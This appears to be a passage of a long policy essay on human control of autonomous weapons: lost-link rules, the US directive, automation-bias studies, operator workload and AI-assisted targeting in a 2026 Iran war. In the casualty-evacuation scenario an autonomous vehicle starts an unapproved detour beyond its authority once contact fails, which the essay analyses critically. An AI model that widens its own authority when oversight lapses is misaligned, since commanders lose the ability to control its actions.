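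Losing the link can therefore be a warning of attack. Suppose armour attacks along the village road on 5% of days, and the link to the aircraft fails on 60% of those days because of jamming and on 6% of other days because of hills, weather or faults. On a day when the link fails, the probability of an attack is 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.06), or about 34%. The villagers should probably start packing when the link fails, whatever the aircraft does next.

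### Five options

The commander has to choose before take-off what the aircraft will do if it loses contact. Suppose the aircraft over the road is armed and normally needs the operator's approval for each attack.

| Option | What the aircraft does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home | Nobody watches the road, and the enemy can clear the sky by jamming |
| Wait | Circles until the link returns | The battery runs low before the jamming stops |
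| Continue the last approved task | Keeps searching, and attacks a vehicle the operator has already approved | The approval is out of date and nobody can withdraw it |
| Continue with narrower authority | Keeps searching but holds fire | The target escapes, or the report arrives too late |
| Continue with wider authority | Chooses and attacks targets by itself | It attacks the wrong vehicle, and the enemy can trigger the extra authority by jamming |

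Returning is the most familiar response, but it can fail here even if the aircraft has seen everything it needed to. A vehicle passing the quarry is 15 kilometres and 30 minutes from the village. The aircraft takes 15 minutes to fly home with the news, which leaves the villagers 15 minutes to get out when they need 20. To give them enough time, the aircraft has to regain contact within ten minutes, by the time it reaches the bridge.

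The aircraft also needs a rule for deciding that it has lost contact, since radios often miss a message or two. If it goes home after five seconds of silence, a hill that briefly blocks the signal could end the mission. If it waits ten minutes, it could attack under an approval that the operator has been trying to withdraw for minutes. Separate timers would help, so that permission to fire lapses within seconds and permission to search lasts much longer. Approvals also need an expiry time, or a "yes" that the operator sent while the road was empty could arrive after villagers had walked onto it.

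For an armed aircraft, narrower authority is usually the best of the five, because it keeps the surveillance and gives up only the attack.

### The directive's rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons had an explicit rule for losing contact with semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon would not select and engage any target or target group that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. If the operator had chosen one vehicle before the link dropped, the weapon could still attack that vehicle, but not a second one that appeared later.

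The U.S. Department of Defense left that sentence out when it reissued the directive in 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) annotated the changes that seemed most significant but didn't mention this one, although he had led the group that drafted the original directive.

The omission probably matters less than it appears to. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, and Scharre notes that the 2023 text makes clear that any weapon with such a mode needs review. With a few exceptions, mainly for defensive weapons, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding. The 2012 rule was not an absolute ban either, because senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside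 it.

The US Department of Defense also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Under the policy's terminate-or-ask rule, a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits and can't reach its operator must terminate the engagement. But designers now have to combine several passages to reach this conclusion, which the policy used to state in one sentence. Restoring that sentence would be an easy improvement to make in the update that the White House ordered in June 2026. A week after that order, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement.

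Another change in 2023 may have larger consequences for lost contact. Under the 2012 version, a supervised autonomous weapon could skip senior review only if it defended a base or platform with people on it. Scharre points out that those people could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped the requirement for people to be nearby, so the Pentagon could put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without that review. If the link to that vessel fails, the operators can neither supervise the weapon nor shut it down by hand, and the directive has no specific rule for that case.

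Both versions also let the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Jamming that made remotely controlled weapons useless during a war would be an obvious reason to ask for a waiver.

### The military case for carrying intent forward

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute argues that a drone should continue its mission after losing contact. Most drones need an operator to fly, navigate and aim, so they become useless when the link is cut. The few autonomous ones follow a plan that they can't change without human input. Armies already rely on the commander's intent to guide subordinates who lose touch with headquarters, and Corbett wants to load a version of it into the drone before launch.

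In Corbett's example, a ground unit is looking for important enemy systems, ranked by priority, in several areas where planners expect to find them. The unit launches its drones, and jamming soon cuts off contact with them.

1. Each drone falls back on the key tasks stored before launch and visits the search areas in order.
2. Its software compares what the camera sees with the list.
3. If satellite navigation has failed too, the drone estimates its position from motion sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings.
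4. When it finds something on the list, it calculates the object's coordinates.
5. It flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards the operator, until it can send the report.
6. The operator gives it the same task again or a new one.

Corbett's drones continue with narrower authority. They may carry weapons, but none of their key tasks is to destroy anything, and people decide whether the artillery should fire. This answers much of the usual objection to letting drones carry on alone, but it leaves those people with old information. If a drone sees a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour and takes six minutes to regain contact, the vehicle will have travelled 3 kilometres before the drone can report it. The method therefore suits parked radars and dug-in guns much better than moving columns.

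Corbett also stores only part of a commander's intent in the drone. The drone has the key tasks, which are discrete and easy to turn into instructions, but not the purpose behind them, so it won't look at a farm track that isn't on its list. Corbett acknowledges that no single military drone yet has all the necessary abilities and that little research has dealt specifically with translating military orders.

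Hepworth and colleagues also argue that if a machine can work only while someone watches it and stands ready to intervene, the enemy can defeat it by attacking the link. Delegating local decisions to the machine removes that weakness. This is a good reason to let machines navigate and search without a link, but a weaker reason to let them attack without one, because the operator needs the link to stop a mistake.

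### The casualty evacuation

Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional evacuation to show what delegation under jamming might look like. A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and needing urgent surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed.

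The order requires the vehicle to report at once if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to "notify me with a recommendation" if a deviation adds more than 5% to the total expected travel time.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3%, which is within its authority, and the commander acknowledges the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this but detects that the message hasn't got through. It sends another message saying that it is in a dead zone and is starting the detour immediately. When the vehicle is partway round, the commander receives the news and replies, approving the detour.

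Hepworth and colleagues call this disciplined initiative, and in their view a good human subordinate would have done much the same. A simple calculation supports this view. If the planned journey takes an hour, the limit is 3 minutes and the detour adds 4 minutes and 12 seconds, which is 72 seconds over. If the last place with a signal was two minutes back, going there to ask and returning to the tree would have added another four minutes. Stopping would have been worse still, because the soldier needed surgery.

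But the detour was also a breach. The order required the vehicle to notify the commander and didn't specify whether it had to wait for an answer. But a recommendation makes little sense unless somebody is going to decide on it, and Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as "originally unapproved". They also leave unclear whether the 7% includes the delay from the dust. If it doesn't, the total is 9 or 10%, close to double the limit.

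Whether the vehicle chose well depends on the information and authority it had when it reached the tree, not on the commander's later approval. The commander accepted a risk that the vehicle had already taken, and the detour had also made a breakdown more likely. If an axle had snapped among the trees, the same decision might have looked reckless.

The general rule behind the decision is the more serious problem. Hepworth and colleagues say the vehicle relaxed the commander's constraints because communications had failed, and they call this a failsafe at a higher level of autonomy. A failsafe normally reduces what a machine may do. If machines gain authority whenever they lose contact, an enemy could loosen the limits on every machine in the area by switching on a jammer.

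The commander could have avoided this by adding one sentence to the order: "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 15%." The vehicle would then have taken the same detour with permission, within a limit the commander had set. The detour was disciplined initiative on this occasion, and it exposed a missing instruction that planners should add to future orders.

### If the action were a strike

Suppose the operator has told the armed aircraft to attack a particular armoured vehicle only within 200 metres of the road, and to ask before attacking it any farther away. The vehicle stops 214 metres from the road, and the aircraft has lost radio contact. The aircraft should not fire, even though the vehicle is only 14 metres past the limit. This holds even if the detour in the evacuation was justified.

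The commander in the scenario could still have ordered the vehicle to turn back from its detour, but a missile strike can't be undone, and approving it afterwards would not help anyone hit by mistake. A mistaken strike may also harm people who have no part in the mission. Holding fire is usually tolerable because the commander loses one target, whereas the soldier could have died if the ambulance had stopped in the woods.

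The aircraft also can't determine why the commander chose 200 metres. The commander may have just picked a round number, or there may be a row of houses at 220. A human pilot might know which, and one who didn't would have good reason to hold fire.

The lost-communications rule of 2012 wouldn't have prevented this strike, because the operator had already selected the vehicle. The terminate-or-ask rule would have, because the target was outside the intended area and the machine, with nobody to ask, would have had to terminate the engagement. A force therefore needs both a rule about which targets the machine may attack without a link and a requirement that every other limit stay in force when the link fails.

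If a missile is heading for a ship and the crew has lost contact with its defensive gun, holding fire may kill them. Even then, the gun should fire only if the commander authorized it before the mission to do so without contact, and only at objects with characteristics that only a missile could have. Losing contact should not itself expand the gun's authority.

### The last stretch of flight in Ukraine

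Jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards two solutions. One is a fibre-optic cable from the operator to the drone, which keeps a person in control until the end of the flight. The other is terminal guidance, in which the operator picks the target and software steers the last stretch.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is the best-known example of the second. Small quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone then lost its radio signal, its software could still adjust the flight path, identify and prioritise targets with the camera, and detonate on impact.

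People therefore chose what to attack, although the software may have chosen which aircraft within a group. The 2012 American rule would have allowed that if the group was specific enough. A row of bombers the operator has marked on the screen would probably qualify. "Any bomber on the airfield" is close to a class of target, which the current directive excludes.

Russia may have gone further. Tan reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. The V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself where jamming has cut off radio control. If so, it either continues with wider authority after losing contact or never needed an operator's authority. The description comes from Russia's enemy, so it is useful but not conclusive evidence.

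Ordinary terminal guidance is easier to justify because it is brief. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 200 metres in about seven seconds, so the operator's judgement is still recent when it hits. Two kilometres would take 72 seconds, long enough for a tank to move off or for someone to walk up to it. The distance at which a force lets operators hand control to the drone therefore limits their authority as well as being a technical specification.

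Outsiders often can't tell whether the operator or the machine chose the target. In 2021 a United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous because it attacked without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer disputes this, and Tan uses the case to show how unclear the category can be. Without a link nobody could intervene, but an operator may have chosen the target a minute earlier. Only the drone's records or the operator could confirm that.

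Lost contact is also a problem for weapons that could attack on their own but are required by procedure to wait for an operator's approval. Tan describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. That procedure works only if the operator can reach the drone. To preserve it under jamming, the software has to treat a missing decision as a refusal.

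No reliable success rate for attacks completed after the link dropped appears to be public, and neither Tan nor Corbett gives one. Any published figure will depend heavily on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for operators to select a target, 45 hit something and 30 disable what they hit. The unit could truthfully report a success rate of 75% (hits among the 60), 45% (hits among all 100) or 30% (targets disabled among all 100). To show that the software helped, the unit would also need to compare its results with those of similar drones flown without the software against similar targets and jamming, and have someone other than the manufacturer check the damage.

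### What the operator needs to see

An operator can lose control of a machine without knowing it. Suppose the operator of the armed aircraft sees villagers on the road and presses "hold". The button lights up because the console has sent the command, but the aircraft never receives it. The operator tells the commander that the aircraft is holding fire, and the commander sends soldiers onto the road to help the villagers. The soldiers are now in front of a weapon that may still fire, even though everyone has followed the procedure.

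The Pentagon's Orchestrator guidance addresses cases like this by requiring software to prevent "false assumptions of control." To comply, the console in the example would have to display "hold sent, no reply" until the aircraft confirmed the command.

Links can also fail in only one direction. If video still arrives but commands don't get through, an operator who sees a clear, live picture will naturally assume that the controls work. The display needs to show the status of each direction separately, give the age of the last message from the aircraft, and mark the aircraft's position as last known. The U.S. Department of Defense requires "transparent feedback on system status". Its example of a readable interface is one that clearly shows which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

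When the link fails completely, the operator can predict what the aircraft is doing only from the rule that the commander set before take-off. Four minutes after losing contact, an aircraft that flies at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 4 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 50 square kilometres. But if its rule is to circle over the quarry and hold fire, the operator knows roughly where it is and can tell the soldiers that it shouldn't shoot.

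This gives a commander another reason to prefer simple rules for lost contact. If the software replans while it is out of contact, as the Orchestrator guidance calls for, each new plan makes the operator's prediction less reliable. A reasonable compromise would let the software replan its route and search within an area the operator knows, while the rules on firing stay fixed until contact returns.

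## How well people supervise machines in practice

An operator with a working radio can correct a machine, but only after noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is and deciding what to do. Arrangements that put a person in charge of a weapon depend on that person doing this, often in less than a minute. The inquiries into three shootdowns give the most detailed evidence of how well crews have done it.

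### Three shootdowns

| Aircraft | What the machine got wrong | What people got wrong | What was wrong with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars | The crew trusted the classification and fired | Broad classification rules, unreliable identification equipment, an isolated battery |
| American F/A-18, April 2003 | Patriot classified it as a ballistic missile | A director ordered the launchers to ready status without expecting them to fire | A change of status could start an attack |
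| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | Very little, since the radar data showed a climbing aircraft | The crew reported a descending one | The large screens didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing |

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's record in the invasion of Iraq and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But Patriot units also shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, thinking it was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had been tracking the pilot's aircraft by mistake.

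Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the 30-day campaign, or roughly one for every 20,500 of the coalition's flights, which numbered about 41,000. The error rate per flight was very low, but friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets in these engagements, or 18%, because Patriot had only nine real missiles to shoot at. Crews had trained to expect missiles, yet almost everything flying above them was friendly.

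The Defense Science Board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links between air defence systems were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control, along with new displays and training. It also acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would call for the automatic design. A crew that questions every track may avoid shooting down a friendly pilot but fail to stop a missile from destroying its own base.

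The psychologist John Hawley put more of the blame on how the US Army prepared its crews. He argued that developers automated the system without thinking enough about the job left to the operators, and that the Army then trained those operators in rote drills. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Accounts differ on how long the crew that fired on the Tornado had to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry put it at about a minute, while ARI reports ten seconds or less. The inquiry also concluded that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. If the British figure is right, the crew had time for a useful check but was not in the habit of making one.

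Iran Air Flight 655 is almost the reverse case. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), compared what the crew remembered with what the ship's Aegis system had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported a fighter descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

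An operator had earlier picked up a military identification code and linked it to the contact. The code probably came from a different aircraft at the shared civilian and military airport. Once the crew believed they were facing an F-14 fighter, they interpreted later information to fit that belief. Investigators called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. The captain of USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft harmless.

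O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, attributes the disaster to overwhelmed people and notes that there was hardly any AI at the time. That is a fair account of the decision to fire, but the display contributed too. The crew had to compare successive altitude readings on small screens during a gun battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended showing the altitude trend on the large screens. A simple program could also have warned the captain that the spoken reports contradicted the radar.

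Telling operators to distrust automation would have helped the Patriot crews but not the *Vincennes* crew, who should have trusted their system more.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews' mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, the person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

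In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out simulated flight tasks with reliable gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

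Cummings applied the idea to weapons in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), which discusses software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators either compared the missiles themselves or received a computer recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, those who received it chose less accurately. This matters for approval control because the operator usually starts from the machine's suggestion.

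The largest experiment is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. How people used the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was described as being.

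A short briefing on AI might therefore make a crew worse at supervising a machine, by moving people from suspicion to overconfidence. But the study didn't test this, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and didn't train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how often a trained air defence crew would err.

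Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions with higher imagined stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw brief images, judged whether each showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to launch a strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, and their decisions became much less accurate. Because the advice was random, participants can't have been responding to the robot's skill.

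There is little evidence on how well people supervise newer systems in realistic conditions. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure in a military hierarchy. It adds that designers optimise many language models for user engagement, which can encourage deference. ARI goes further, stating that "on the loop" supervision collapses under realistic operational conditions. The experiments show only that it often fails, and they rarely show how a practised crew performs with a well-designed display.

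Even an attentive supervisor can make a good machine worse. Let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *h* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the supervisor wrongly overrules. The supervisor improves overall accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *h* > *a* × *f*.

If a machine is right in 95 of 100 cases, a supervisor who catches 60% of its errors corrects three of the five. But if the supervisor also overrules 5% of the machine's correct answers, nearly five correct answers become wrong. Together they are right in about 93 cases, fewer than the machine alone.

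This changes if the supervisor can only cancel attacks and a wrong attack is much worse than a missed one. With the illustrative weight of 50 to 1 used earlier for the abort threshold, the condition becomes 50 × 0.05 × *h* > 0.95 × *f*, or *h* > 0.38*f*. A supervisor who wrongly cancels 5% of good attacks is then worth having if they catch 2% of the bad ones. People are therefore most useful for stopping irreversible actions, and least useful for correcting a reliable machine on routine matters such as where to point the camera.

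### How many machines one person can supervise

Operators also make more mistakes when they have too much to watch. Olsen and Goodrich gave a simple way to estimate the limit, called fan-out, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

systems per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. If an aircraft can search unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time, one operator can supervise 11 such aircraft, attending to the other 10 while the first one searches.

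That figure leaves the operator no spare time, because each of the 11 aircraft needs 1 minute of attention in every 11. It also assumes that aircraft need help one at a time. If three detect vehicles at once, the operator reaches the third after two minutes, and a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time.

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). Waiting includes time in the queue and time lost because the operator hasn't noticed that a machine needs help:

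systems per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

| Assumption | Calculation | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 10 / 1 + 1 | 11 |
| One minute of waiting on average | 10 / (1 + 1) + 1 | 6 |
| No waiting, but the operator is busy at most 70% of the time | 0.7 × 11 | 7 |

The 70% figure comes from Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while handling other duties. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Performance dropped once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. Because the missiles were highly autonomous, operators were limited by their capacity to make decisions, not by the work of steering.

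Trials for DARPA's OFFSET programme produced a much larger estimate of how many robots one person can supervise. Small drones and ground robots operated together at military training sites designed to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker analysed the final exercise in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). They estimated the swarm commander's workload from body sensors and other measures, using an algorithm that combines five components of workload. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, sometimes in difficult conditions. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can deploy 100 robots.

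The result fits the fan-out formula better than it first appears to, because the commander gave tactics to groups of robots rather than to each robot. Someone who directs ten groups of ten has about ten things to supervise. The commander also belonged to the team that built the system, so an ordinary officer might manage fewer.

Directing 100 robots is also much easier than judging 100 attacks. In the earlier example, an operator needs nine seconds to understand a picture and decide. If each of 100 armed drones sent an approval request once every 20 minutes, the operator would spend 15 of those minutes, or 75% of the time, on requests alone.

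Veto control would be worse because requests can arrive together. If two alerts arrived at once, even a 20-second veto window would be too short. The operator would finish with the first after 10 seconds and the second after 19, but the second veto would not take effect until 21.5 seconds. A force that buys software for commanding large swarms should therefore count the decisions it expects each operator to make, as well as the number of drones.

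### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

The number of targets set the pace in the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence feeds and helps staff plan strikes. O'Connor reports that Maven helped the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

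Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (quoted in Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee that the number of users had grown fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold, and presented the tools as a way to "amplify human judgment".

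A military can carefully review a thousand targets in a day, even though that is one every 86 seconds, because many people can review targets at the same time and do much of the work beforehand. At thirty minutes per target, the review would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The United States could have found that many reviewers. The public record doesn't show how many there were, how long they spent on each target, or how often they rejected one. These figures would be far better evidence of human control than the promise that a human decides.

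Critics think the reviews were too hurried. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports. Their central concern was that software may produce targets faster than people can verify them, which would make approval a formality (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times).

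The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which appears to be the notice for the same hearing, lists five witnesses. Two work for Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and none represents the Pentagon or Palantir. Congress therefore heard a serious argument about speed from outsiders, but not the review times that would confirm or refute it.

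Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who is on the list, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence. He also warned that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can have outsized effects. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the programme that produced Maven, is much closer to the technology but has similar worries. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), he warns of people relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

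### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is uncertain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Two US officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said a preliminary military finding was that American forces carried out the attack.

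The immediate cause was probably outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) discusses reported findings that the Americans had relied on old data that still treated the school site as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood less than 100 yards from the base and, Air Force Times reports, had once been inside its perimeter. But satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016 at the latest, and the school had its own website.

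AI's role in the strike is disputed. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts. They think the compound was on a list people had built over decades, and that analysts overlooked changes in the images or failed to record the school in the database. They say the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, and that a computer comparison of old and new images might have prevented the strike. But O'Connor summarises media reports that include over-reliance on AI among the causes. More than 120 House Democrats have asked the Pentagon whether Maven identified the school as a target.

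The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Given this reporting, Maven might have proposed the site, given an old entry a high priority, or only helped staff process the list faster than they could check it.

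Later reporting focused less on the analysts than on their commanders. CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to two of the sources, the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

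If these accounts are accurate, automation bias is at most part of the explanation, because the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it. Speed would still matter, because a one-day check feels like a longer delay to a staff that can plan a strike in minutes. A better design would keep any target with expired data off the strike list until a named officer had recorded a reason for waiving the check.

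The military investigation could answer some of these questions, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Even a full report may not show what the software did. When reporters asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Targeting software should at least record what it recommended, which warnings it displayed and how long each reviewer looked at them.

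### People without machines

People also make terrible targeting mistakes without automation, though its critics sometimes compare it with careful human judgement. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three Chinese citizens. TRT World draws a parallel between that bombing and Minab.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a similar failure. In 2009 Ramos commanded a US Army Ranger platoon that had been fighting in the Afghan mountains for 20 hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and both the snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The reports probably seemed to confirm one another because everyone was already expecting the enemy, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* had been.

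Ramos accepts that software that combines sensor feeds and flags contradictions might have changed the outcome. But Ramos wants the machine to inform the decision to kill, not make it, at least in close ground combat, where a soldier has to work out what people intend. Flagging contradictions also avoids some of the problems of recommending targets, because it gives the operator a reason to stop and think.

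A fair comparison between people and machines would need error rates for both on similar targets, which armed forces don't publish. Individual disasters don't show how often errors occur. Larry Lewis, an analyst who briefed the Defense Science Board's Patriot inquiry in 2003, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up the same errors. Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

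### How much training and better displays help

In the laboratory, training improves how people supervise automation, but only partly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but they still didn't check everything they needed to. The researchers concluded that the training might not be enough to prevent errors.

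Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors, in which they follow bad advice from the machine, but not omission errors, in which they overlook what the machine has missed. Two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding either kind. A second operator on the road mission would therefore probably be more useful watching unflagged video than looking at the same alerts as the first.

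Military experience is less encouraging. The Defense Science Board called for new training in 2005, but when DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, assessed Patriot in a test that ended in January 2013, it found that training still didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. Training may work when armies do it properly, but the US Army still wasn't doing so a decade after the shootdowns.

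Realistic exercises are hard to arrange because the dangerous cases are rare. An exercise that matched the Iraq campaign would show a crew more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, which would take more time than any army has. If instructors fill every session with missiles to keep it interesting, crews learn to expect an attack whenever an alarm sounds. Some sessions should contain false alarms and no real threat, and others should include a threat that the software misses.

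The evidence on displays consists mostly of design faults that investigators found after accidents. A climb indicator would plausibly have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, but it is harder to estimate how many mistakes such an indicator prevents. Experiments with trained crews and realistic workloads could measure this by changing one display feature at a time.

Crews also need to hear about real errors soon after they happen. After the Minab strike, analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a wider review of the intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. US Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews, so the staff still choosing targets in Iran had little chance to learn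 from the mistake.

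## Rules on human control and responsibility for the outcome

After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, relatives, courts and other officers want to know who had a duty to prevent it. Armed forces assign most of those duties long before a strike, in rules about who approves a weapon, who may use it and which decisions a person must still make. Many of these rules are policies that a government can change on its own, and most of the law on the subject predates machines that choose targets.

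### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The main US rule is the Department of Defense directive that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said the appropriate level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. It added that human judgment doesn't require manual control, only human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

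Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's crew under missile attack can't judge each shot as carefully as someone watching a village road. But the phrase doesn't specify whether limits set at noon are enough for an attack at 4 p.m., so officers on either side could cite it.

The directive also sets more concrete duties. The military services must test each weapon, arrange a legal review and certify that operators are trained to use it. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region, must use the weapon in ways that match its design, testing and approval. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. If the army tested and approved its aircraft only for open desert, a commander who flew it over a wooded village could breach the policy even if the software worked perfectly.

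The 2023 text of the directive requires tests of whether a weapon's AI is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it, but leaves the detailed standards to several Pentagon offices. NOTUS is therefore only partly right in reporting that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific ways to test it.

### Senior review

Three senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, and they require more at the second review.

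| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
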